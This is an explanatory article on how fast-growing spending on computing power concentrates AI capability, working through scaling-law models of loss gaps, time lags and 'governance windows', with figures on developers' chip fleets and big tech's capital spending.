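# How growing investment in computing power concentrates AI capability, and what a lasting lead does to safety

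## Computing power, scaling and what it means to be ahead

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a handful of companies, and the biggest spenders have been tripling or quadrupling their spending on computing power every year. More computing power tends to produce better models, so the developer that spends the most may reach new capabilities first. Whether such a lead makes the world safer is an open question in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI systems that are misused or go wrong. A developer far ahead might use the time to prepare defences, or might feel able to slow down. It might also gain a great deal of power and make mistakes that nobody else can notice.

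### Training, running and measuring a model

AI researchers use "compute" to mean the computing operations used to train or run a model, and also the chips that perform them. They count the operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is an arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use compute. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, known as its weights or parameters. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also uses compute. Much of the improvement in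 recent "reasoning" systems comes from working through intermediate steps before answering, which takes more compute at every use.

For a language model, pre-training consists largely of predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Loss is the model's average error at this task. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

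L = A C^(−α) + L0

Here L is the loss and C the training compute. L0 is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because human text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues take A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 from earlier work. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.26, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by about 0.04 and takes 100,000 times as many additional operations.

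Raw operations are a poor measure for comparing different years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying compute by the gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and that algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so a developer with a constant budget gets 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. They assume every developer gets these gains whatever its budget, which overstates small developers' progress to the extent that large ones keep their best methods secret. In their model, the largest developers differ from the rest because their spending also grows about 3.6-fold a year.

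### Who has the compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers use. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed fleet of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. As the group sets out in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many low-precision operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

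| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide because companies seldom disclose their chips, so Epoch AI has to make its estimates from electrical power, spending and press reports. OpenAI has disclosed the most. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI converts into a 17-fold rise in computing power.

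Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five together probably have under half of the world's AI compute. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. That world total assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If the delay were six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had about half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and AI for biology, images and other uses. The leaders' share is rising, since OpenAI's compute has lately grown about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled in 2025, though the supply of chips must eventually limit it.

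Using compute is also different from owning it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's compute, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably had access to less than half of that, since Google rents out capacity and has other uses for it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Newer figures suggest that the order in the table is already shifting. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at threefold a year, and it has committed about $50 billion for the whole of 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September 2026, nearly as much as OpenAI had nine months earlier, but it rents part of this to a competitor. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash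 to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029, so a developer with enough money can apparently build its lead on capacity rented from a rival.

Developers also do not use all of this compute to make better models. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and at least two thirds to training, research and internal use. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Two developers with the same amount of compute can therefore devote quite different amounts to their next model.

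### More compute, better scores, earlier arrival

Calling one developer "ahead" can mean that it has more compute, that its models do better on a stated measure at a given date (a capability gap), or that it reached a given level of capability sooner (a lag, measured as the time until the follower reaches the same level). People easily switch between these meanings, which can give very different impressions.

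Suppose a leader trains with 10^25 FLOP of effective compute and a follower with 10^23, and both budgets stay fixed from then on. The leader has 100 times as much compute, but the scaling law above gives losses of 1.84 for the leader and 1.99 for the follower, so the follower's loss is only about 8 percent higher. Shared progress multiplies the follower's effective compute by 3.9 a year, so it needs about three years and four months to reach the leader's present level.

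Five years later, the compute ratio is still 100 and the lag is still three years and four months, because both developers have moved forward at the same pace. The gap in loss, however, has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.05. The follower has nearly caught up in loss but is as far behind in time as before.

The example also assumes that equal compute yields equal models, which is not true in practice. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a survey of the industry, counts only five companies that have been able to spend the several billion dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and judges that three of them are not succeeding despite the spending. Its clearest example is Meta, which had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but no leading general-purpose model. Anthropic had roughly two thirds of OpenAI's compute at that date, yet in late 2026 it had the top-scoring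 public model on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports. A large amount of compute seems nearly necessary to compete at the frontier, but it does not determine how the companies there rank.

### A window with two edges

Gundlach and colleagues built their model to argue that leads fade. They compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one whose training budget stays at $1,000, and find that the gap in loss between them widens and then narrows. In a short policy discussion, they call the years when the gap is wide a "governance window", during which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers, and trusted organisations can gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures before such models are widespread.

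The paper therefore suggests that very heavy investment by a safe organisation could improve safety, if the benefits of centralisation and of a longer window before capabilities spread are strong enough. The organisation would have highly capable systems much earlier than consumers do, and so more time for safety research. The paper also calls this window "a double-edged sword", because it lets small groups accumulate power and influence.

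The passage infers a lag in time from a gap in loss. The graph behind it shows how the difference in loss changes with the rate of investment, but safety research needs time, and in the example above the loss gap falls by two thirds while the lag stays the same. Defence depends on the preparation window, the period in which only the leader has a particular dangerous capability, and a curve of average prediction error does not give the length of that window. The passage also assumes that the heavy investor is a safe organisation, though the mathematics does not depend on this. A careless developer that invested the same amount would gain the same lead, and even a careful developer improves safety only if it uses the lead for safety work.

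### Ahead of whom

The meek developer with $1,000 stands for the general public, and a lead over the public matters mostly for misuse. Gundlach and colleagues warn that once strong models are as common as computers, individuals might gain dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons. Individuals can skip training by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and running or altering it on their own hardware. The relevant follower is therefore the best-funded developer willing to publish its model, which is much closer behind the leader than a hobbyist is. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Such developers can also save compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

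A lead over other companies is harder to keep than a lead over the public, because the nearest competitors also have budgets in the billions and raise them at similar rates. Estimates of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 overlap so much that either company may have had more. A company can therefore be far ahead of the public but level with its closest rival. It then cannot keep a preparation window open by holding back its own model, since the rival may release an equally capable one the next week. It also can't slow down much without falling behind.

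When governments discuss a lead, they usually mean a lead over other countries, counting all of a country's developers together. The United States has a very strong position in compute. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the country has more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Yet ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China lags by only about six to seven months, and that the lag would be about twice as long if Chinese developers could not follow so closely behind American ones.

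The safety argument for this lead is that it gives the leader room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

These leads are linked. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models in cyber capabilities. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, American companies can expect their lead over the public to be at most about as long as the American lead over China.

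## How growing investment becomes a capability lead

A developer's lead over the public, its rivals or another country's companies begins with money, which buys the compute that improves performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models these two steps and explains why a leader can stay ahead even as its past achievements become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues put a scaling law and growing budgets into a similar model, which makes it possible to calculate when the leader's advantage in loss is greatest.

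### One kind of progress, two effects

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer invests i dollars. Hardware converts the money into a compute budget, b = f_h(i), and algorithms convert the compute into performance, p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as loss. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

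Both conversions improve every year, which shifts the whole curve of performance against investment. A given level of performance now costs less, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. Any given budget, including the largest, also buys more performance, which is the performance effect. Better chips and algorithms therefore let a small developer copy last year's best model and also let the leader train a better one.

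Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of actor: large compute investors who try to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that level first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well past X. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the work, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has when the secondary actor reaches X.

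The model has no numbers, but its delays can be estimated using growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose the three actors can spend $100 million, $1 million and $1,000 on training, and the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 3.92-fold a year. The secondary actor has to wait about 3.4 years for the cost to fall 100-fold, and the individual about 8.4 years for it to fall 100,000-fold. As long as the budgets stay fixed, these delays are the same for Capability Y and every later capability.

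In practice, budgets change, mostly those of the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021. They also compare OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, with GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. That is an increase of up to 2.8 times a year. A developer that raises its budget moves right along the curve while the curve moves up, so it reaches Capability X sooner than it otherwise would.

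The large investor's lead, measured in years, also grows as its budget does. If the large investor in the example raises its budget 3.57-fold a year while the other two keep theirs constant, after one year it can spend $357 million, or 357,000 times the individual's budget. The individual then needs about 9.4 years to match a capability that the large investor first reaches at that level of spending. Each further year of growth adds about eleven months to the lag.

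Pilz and colleagues expect growing investment to extend the leaders' lead for at least the near future, although they think exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. The size of the lead in performance depends on how steeply performance rises with compute, which their curves can't establish because they are only illustrations. They add that if returns to compute diminish quickly, the leader's advantage should shrink, much as it would if performance had a ceiling.

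### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

The access effect is easy to observe. Pilz and colleagues give two examples, both now old. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of roughly 3.8-fold a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match that model's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. More recently, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019 and that a slightly better model now costs about $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

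These are only three cases, and they concern quite different models, but their values all lie between 2.5 and 4. The 3.92 that Gundlach and colleagues use for shared progress therefore looks a little high but not unreasonable.

The cost of running a model has fallen much faster than the cost of training one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The paper finds that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

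The rate at which costs fall varies widely around the average. Roodman and Bye find a fall of 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier work cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, and only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. The fall also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the early rate overstates how quickly a follower's own costs fall.

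Users also still depend on the leader even when its model is cheap to run. OpenAI, for example, can refuse requests to GPT-5.6 Luna or withdraw the model. Open-weight models avoid this dependence, and Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best ones that can run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. In the worked example above, an individual who had to train a model alone with $1,000 would be more than eight years behind.

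### The gap in loss

Gundlach and colleagues study only the slower route, in which the follower trains its own model. Both the leader and the follower start with a budget of $1,000. The follower's budget stays fixed, while the leader's grows each year by a factor g_i. They derive g_i from the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, so spending must have grown by a factor of 5/1.4, or 3.57, a year.

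Both developers benefit from shared progress, g = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92. After t years the follower's effective compute is g^t C0 and the leader's is (g g_i)^t C0. Putting these into the scaling law and subtracting gives the gap in loss:

gap = A (g^t C0)^(−α) − A ((g g_i)^t C0)^(−α)

The first term is the follower's reducible loss and the second is the leader's. The irreducible part, L0, cancels because it is the same for both. At the assumed 10^17 operations per dollar, $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP. With A = 1070 and α = 0.155, both developers start with a reducible loss of 0.85.

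The follower's effective compute then grows 3.92-fold a year, which removes 19 percent of its remaining reducible loss each year. The leader's grows 14-fold, which removes 34 percent. The formula gives these values:

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 2 | $12,700 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
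| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |

The gap rises and then falls because the leader removes a larger share of its remainder each year and so has less left to remove later. In the first year the leader removes 34 percent of 0.85, which is 0.29, while the follower removes only 0.16. After five years the leader has 0.11 left and removes about 0.04 in the next year. The follower still has 0.29 left and removes 19 percent of it, which is about 0.06. The follower is now improving by more than the leader each year, although its budget is still $1,000 and the leader's is in the hundreds of thousands.

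The gap is widest at the moment when the two are improving equally fast. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of this peak:

t = ln[ln(g g_i) / ln g] / (α ln g_i)

With the paper's values, the gap peaks at t ≈ 3.3 years, when it is about 24 percent of the starting reducible loss. The exponent α affects when the peak comes but not its height relative to that loss. Gundlach and colleagues also try α = 0.057, from an older scaling law in which loss falls more slowly with compute. The formula then puts the peak at about nine years (the paper says about ten), again at 24 percent, and the leader's advantage also takes longer to fade.

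The paper calls this maximum an "inflection point", but in mathematics that term means the point where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. On this curve that happens at about 6.7 years, when the gap is shrinking fastest. The paper's use of the term is easy to misread. A research brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), describes the inflection point as the stage at which extra spending stops bringing meaningful gains. That overstates what happens in the model. The leader still removes 34 percent of its reducible loss each year, and the gap would close faster if it stopped raising its budget.

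*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by all three original authors, more accurately describes a "one-time peak", after which the gap quickly approaches zero. But with the values used here, the gap takes about six years after the peak to fall by half. The table also shows how much the leader has to spend in the meantime. Fifteen years of growth at this rate would take a $1,000 budget to about $200 billion, so the growth would probably have to slow down before the gap had disappeared.

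The follower's lag in time keeps growing as long as the leader's spending grows like this, even after the gap in loss starts to shrink. At 3.3 years, when the gap in loss is widest, the follower needs another 3.1 years to reach the leader's current loss. At ten years it needs another 9.3 years, although the gap in loss is less than half as wide. Whether the longer lag or the smaller gap matters more depends on what a given reduction in loss allows a model to do.

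### When the peak comes

The gap between the leaders and a follower is widest 3.3 years after the date when the follower's budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model. Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017 for a budget of $1,000, so the gap for a developer with that budget should have been widest around 2020. For a developer with $25,000 to $50,000, which they give as the cost of GPT-2, the date is 2019 and the gap peaks in the early to middle 2020s.

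The leader's advantage peaks later over followers with larger budgets. If $100 million was a leading budget in 2023, as the reported cost of GPT-4 suggests, the gap between the leader and a developer that has stayed at $100 million since then should be widest in about 2026. On this model, the leader's advantage over a well-funded company that has stopped raising its budget may be peaking only now, long after its advantage over hobbyists peaked.

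The leaders' spending rose more abruptly than the smooth curve shows. A budget that started at $1,000 in 2017 and grew 3.57-fold a year would have been about $45,000 in 2020, but GPT-3 cost roughly a hundred times that. With the reported costs, the formula gives a gap in loss to the $1,000 developer of about 0.33 in 2020, compared with 0.20 on the smooth curve. For 2023, with GPT-4 at $100 million, it gives 0.20, compared with 0.17 on the curve. The real leaders were probably further ahead than the paper's example implies, although even on these figures their advantage in loss shrank from 2020 to 2023.

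More recent growth rates fit the assumptions fairly well. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research that found the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, almost exactly the paper's 3.57. The rate of shared progress is less certain. If it were Karpathy's 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.92, the follower's gap would peak after 4.4 years at 31 percent of the starting reducible loss. The follower depends entirely on shared progress, so slower progress leaves it further behind for longer.

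### The test against benchmark scores

Gundlach and colleagues also model a user who only runs models and has a fixed budget per token. They assume that the size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, a cautious reading of the price data. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much training compute, because developers also train larger models on more data. The ninefold growth in affordable size therefore corresponds to about an 81-fold yearly increase in training compute, compared with 14-fold for the leader. The user catches up quickly, and the gap falls to zero once the user can afford to run the leader's own model, assuming the leader makes it available.

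To test this prediction, they took scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from the Artificial Analysis website. They compared the best model at any price with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The scores converged markedly, as the model of running costs predicts. They had expected reasoning to work against convergence, since the best systems can use much more compute on each answer. However, the data are sparse, and a price per token does not show how many tokens a model needs to answer a question. Convergence at a fixed price also does not mean that small developers are catching up, because a cheap model may come from the leader itself, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

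The evidence on training budgets is weaker. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on a model, so Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough substitute and compared models with 7 billion parameters to the best models. The gap seems to have stayed the same or grown, but they call the result inconclusive. Parameter count is also a doubtful substitute, because a developer can improve a small model by training it for longer than usual or by distilling a larger one into it. Two models of the same size may have cost very different amounts to train.

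Timing does not settle the matter either. Gundlach and colleagues take 2023 as the year when 7-billion-parameter models were state of the art, which puts the predicted peak in the gap at around 2027, so a gap that had not begun to shrink by 2025 would fit their prediction. Yet the largest gap in their benchmark data came in 2023 and 2024, and they acknowledge that this departs from the prediction if it reflects a real trend. The starting date is also hard to accept, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. An earlier start would move the predicted peak closer to the observed one, but then the gap for small models should already have been shrinking, and the parameter data do not show that. The paper's main claim, that developers with small training budgets will catch up in performance, therefore rests much more on the formula than on the data.

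## Why faster spending growth adds less and less

When a leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year, the gap in loss between it and a follower with a fixed budget peaks at about 24 percent of the starting reducible loss. Doubling the leader's growth factor widens that gap by only a third. The lag in years also changes only slightly with faster growth.

### Doubling the growth factor

The table below uses the model of Gundlach and colleagues, in which both developers start with $1,000. Only the leader's investment growth factor varies. The gaps are percentages of the starting reducible loss.

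| Growth factor | Leader's budget after 5 years | Peak gap | Year of peak | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57 | $580,000 | 23.8% | 3.3 | 21.8% | 10.4% |
| 7.14 | $19 million | 31.8% | 2.9 | 27.1% | 11.5% |
| 14.28 | $590 million | 37.9% | 2.6 | 30.3% | 11.8% |
| 28.56 | $19 billion | 42.9% | 2.4 | 32.1% | 12.0% |

The first doubling raises the peak by 8 percentage points, the next by 6 and the last by 5. Each doubling also multiplies the leader's budget in year five by 32, so every additional point costs far more than the one before.

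Returns diminish because the leader's reducible loss cannot fall below zero, so the gap can never exceed the reducible loss the follower has left. The follower still has 35 percent of the starting amount after five years and 12 percent after ten. By year ten, the leader with the ordinary growth factor is 10.4 points ahead, so even unlimited money could add less than two points. A leader growing 14.28-fold a year would by then need a budget of about $350 trillion, roughly three times the world's annual output.

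Pilz and colleagues describe the same effect in a much older technology, handwritten digit recognition. Programs passed 99 percent accuracy on this task in the early 2000s, so later investors could raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried different investment paths, including one in which the growth of AI training slows or stops after five years, for example because energy or data runs short. They were surprised to find that this barely changes the gap in loss, which they attribute to the steep diminishing returns that the leader already faces. The formula confirms that the effect is small. If the leader's budget stops growing after five years, the gap at ten years is 7.5 percent of the starting reducible loss instead of 10.4, a difference of about 0.02 in loss. A larger initial budget matters even less. A leader that starts with $10,000 instead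 of $1,000 has a gap of 10.9 percent after ten years.

The paper nevertheless predicts that very heavy investment will give a safe organisation time for research. Calculating in years instead of loss shows whether it does.

### From loss to years

Suppose that a capability appears once a model's effective compute reaches M times the starting level, whoever trains the model. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g × g_i each year and the follower's by shared progress, g = 3.92, alone. Setting each equal to M and taking logarithms gives the two arrival times:

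leader: t = ln M / ln(g g_i)

follower: t = ln M / ln g

The difference between them is the lag or, for a dangerous capability, the preparation window.

If M is one million, both developers go from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. The follower needs ln(1,000,000) / ln(3.92) = 13.8 / 1.37 ≈ 10.1 years to do this.

| Growth factor | Leader arrives (years) | Follower arrives (years) | Window (years) | Leader's budget on arrival |
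|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 4.9 | $780,000 |
| 7.14 | 4.1 | 10.1 | 6.0 | $3.5 million |
| 14.28 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | $9.2 million |
| 28.56 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 7.2 | $18 million |

Doubling the growth factor lengthens the window by about 13 months, and doubling it again adds less than nine. All of this added time comes at the start of the window, because the leader arrives earlier, and the dangerous capability already exists somewhere during that time. The follower arrives after 10.1 years in every row because its progress depends only on g, so the window cannot exceed 10.1 years however much the leader spends.

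The last column offers another way to see why the returns diminish. When the leader reaches the capability, training such a model costs the leader's whole budget, and the follower has to wait until the cost has fallen to $1,000. Because the cost falls 3.92-fold a year, the window is

ln(leader's budget on arrival / follower's budget) / ln g

With $780,000 against $1,000, this again gives 4.9 years. Each tenfold increase in the leader's budget on arrival adds 1.7 years, so the window grows with the logarithm of that budget. The budget in the third row is nearly twelve times the budget in the first, but the window is only 1.8 years longer.

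These figures are calculations from the paper's assumptions, and Gundlach and colleagues do not give them. An appendix to the follow-up by Fogelson and colleagues offers a check, because it expresses the same relation in a different form. There, the follower at time t has the effective compute that the leader had at time ρt, where

ρ = ln g / ln(g g_i)

Fogelson and colleagues use somewhat newer growth factors: 1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for investment. These give ρ ≈ 0.55, so in year ten the follower is where the leader was in year five and a half. They also shorten the window for a million-fold increase from 4.9 years to 4.7.

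The exponent α of the scaling law affects when the loss gap peaks but not the lag, so changing it leaves the window unchanged. The rate of shared progress matters much more. If it were 2.5-fold a year, as Karpathy's figures for GPT-2 suggest, the leader would arrive after 6.3 years and the follower after 15.1. The resulting window of 8.8 years is longer than any in the table.

A weaker assumption is that the two developers differ only in budget and convert money into effective compute equally well. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher growth factor for the leader. The real factor may therefore be larger than one calculated from budgets alone, though the returns to raising it further diminish in the same way.

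### A longer lag behind a smaller gap

In the formulas, the lag is proportional to ln M, and M is higher for each new level of capability, so the lag keeps growing even as the loss gap shrinks. The next table holds the leader's growth factor at 3.57 and covers capabilities that need increasing amounts of effective compute.

| M | Leader arrives (years) | Follower arrives (years) | Lag (years) | Loss gap when the leader arrives |
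|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 23% |
| One million | 5.2 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 21% |
| One billion | 7.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 15% |
| One trillion | 10.5 | 20.2 | 9.8 | 10% |

From the first row to the last, the lag quadruples while the gap in loss falls by more than half.

This also changes how to interpret the paper's test in which growth stops after five years. From then on, the leader's budget stays at 580 times the follower's, and the lag settles at 4.7 years. If growth had continued, the lag would have been 9.3 years for a capability the leader reaches in year ten. Stopping growth therefore cuts that lag in half, even though it barely changes the loss gap. Investment does give the leader more time, as the paper suggests, but sustaining growth for longer lengthens the lag more than raising the growth factor does for a capability only a few years away.

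### When the leader's spending also helps the follower

A leader's spending also speeds up the follower, which the calculations so far have left out. A leader that buys far more chips helps pay for the development of better ones, and some of the methods its researchers discover reach other developers. Suppose that doubling the leader's growth factor to 7.14 also raises shared progress from 3.92-fold to 5-fold a year. The leader then arrives after 3.9 years and the follower after 8.6, so the window is 4.7 years. That is slightly shorter than before the leader doubled its growth factor, and the follower gets the capability a year and a half sooner.

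The figure of 5 is only an illustration. A smaller rise in shared progress, to about 4.8, would already cancel the whole gain from doubling the growth factor.

There is little direct evidence on the size of this spillover from spending to shared progress. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. But it attributes the growth in spending to the efficiency gains, because the performance effect makes large training runs more profitable. The parallel rise is compatible with spillover but does not establish it.

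Heavy spending can also hold followers back by raising the price of compute. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. In the model, a single price rise of that size sets a follower with a fixed budget back by about ten weeks. If the leader also pays the higher price, it loses about five weeks because its effective compute grows faster, so the window lengthens by about five weeks. This is small compared with the spillover in the example, although repeated price rises would add up.

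### When the follower's budget grows too

Companies, unlike hobbyists, raise their budgets. If the follower's budget grows by a factor g_f each year, it arrives after ln M / ln(g g_f) years, and the window for a million-fold increase shrinks quickly as g_f rises. In this table the leader's growth factor is again 3.57, so it always arrives after 5.2 years.

| Follower's growth factor | Follower arrives (years) | Window (years) |
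|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed budget) | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

A follower that only doubles its budget each year removes more than two thirds of the window. The leader could respond by doubling its growth factor to 7.14, which would lengthen the window from 1.5 years to 2.6. If the follower then tripled its budget each year, the window would return to 1.5 years. Both would have the capability about a year earlier but would have spent much more to get it.

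When two developers' budgets grow at the same rate, the lag between them for a given growth rate depends only on the ratio of their budgets. A competitor that always spends a tenth as much as the leader is ten and a half months behind if both budgets grow 3.57-fold a year. If both grow 7.14-fold, it is only about eight months behind, because it takes less time to reach the level the leader has already reached. Faster spending growth across the industry therefore shortens the leader's lead, even when each developer's share of the spending stays the same.

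### Where the money comes from

In all these calculations, spending grows for as long as the example requires. The companies that build most of the data centres are increasing their investment much more slowly. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from spring 2023 to early 2026. Their capital expenditure (purchases of property and equipment) grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before any investment) grew about 23 percent. If these trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

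The forecast proved accurate. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow. Spending had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. Alphabet and Meta began spending more than their cash flow well before Epoch AI's trend projected, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was also negative the quarter before, according to Financial Express' *Why Google shares plunged over 10%*. Meta's also turned negative in the third quarter, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

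The companies have covered the difference by borrowing, selling shares and almost ending share buybacks. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in a single quarter. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) reports that Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion from investors. The credit rating agency S&P expects Meta to run a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027, which Meta disputes. This doesn't mean the money is about to run out, since Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, and when Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, investors offered to buy about $115 billion. But further growth now depends on what lenders and shareholders will finance, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10 percent in after-hours trading when it reported its results.

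Forecasters have underestimated this spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' average forecast for 2026 AI capital expenditure rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

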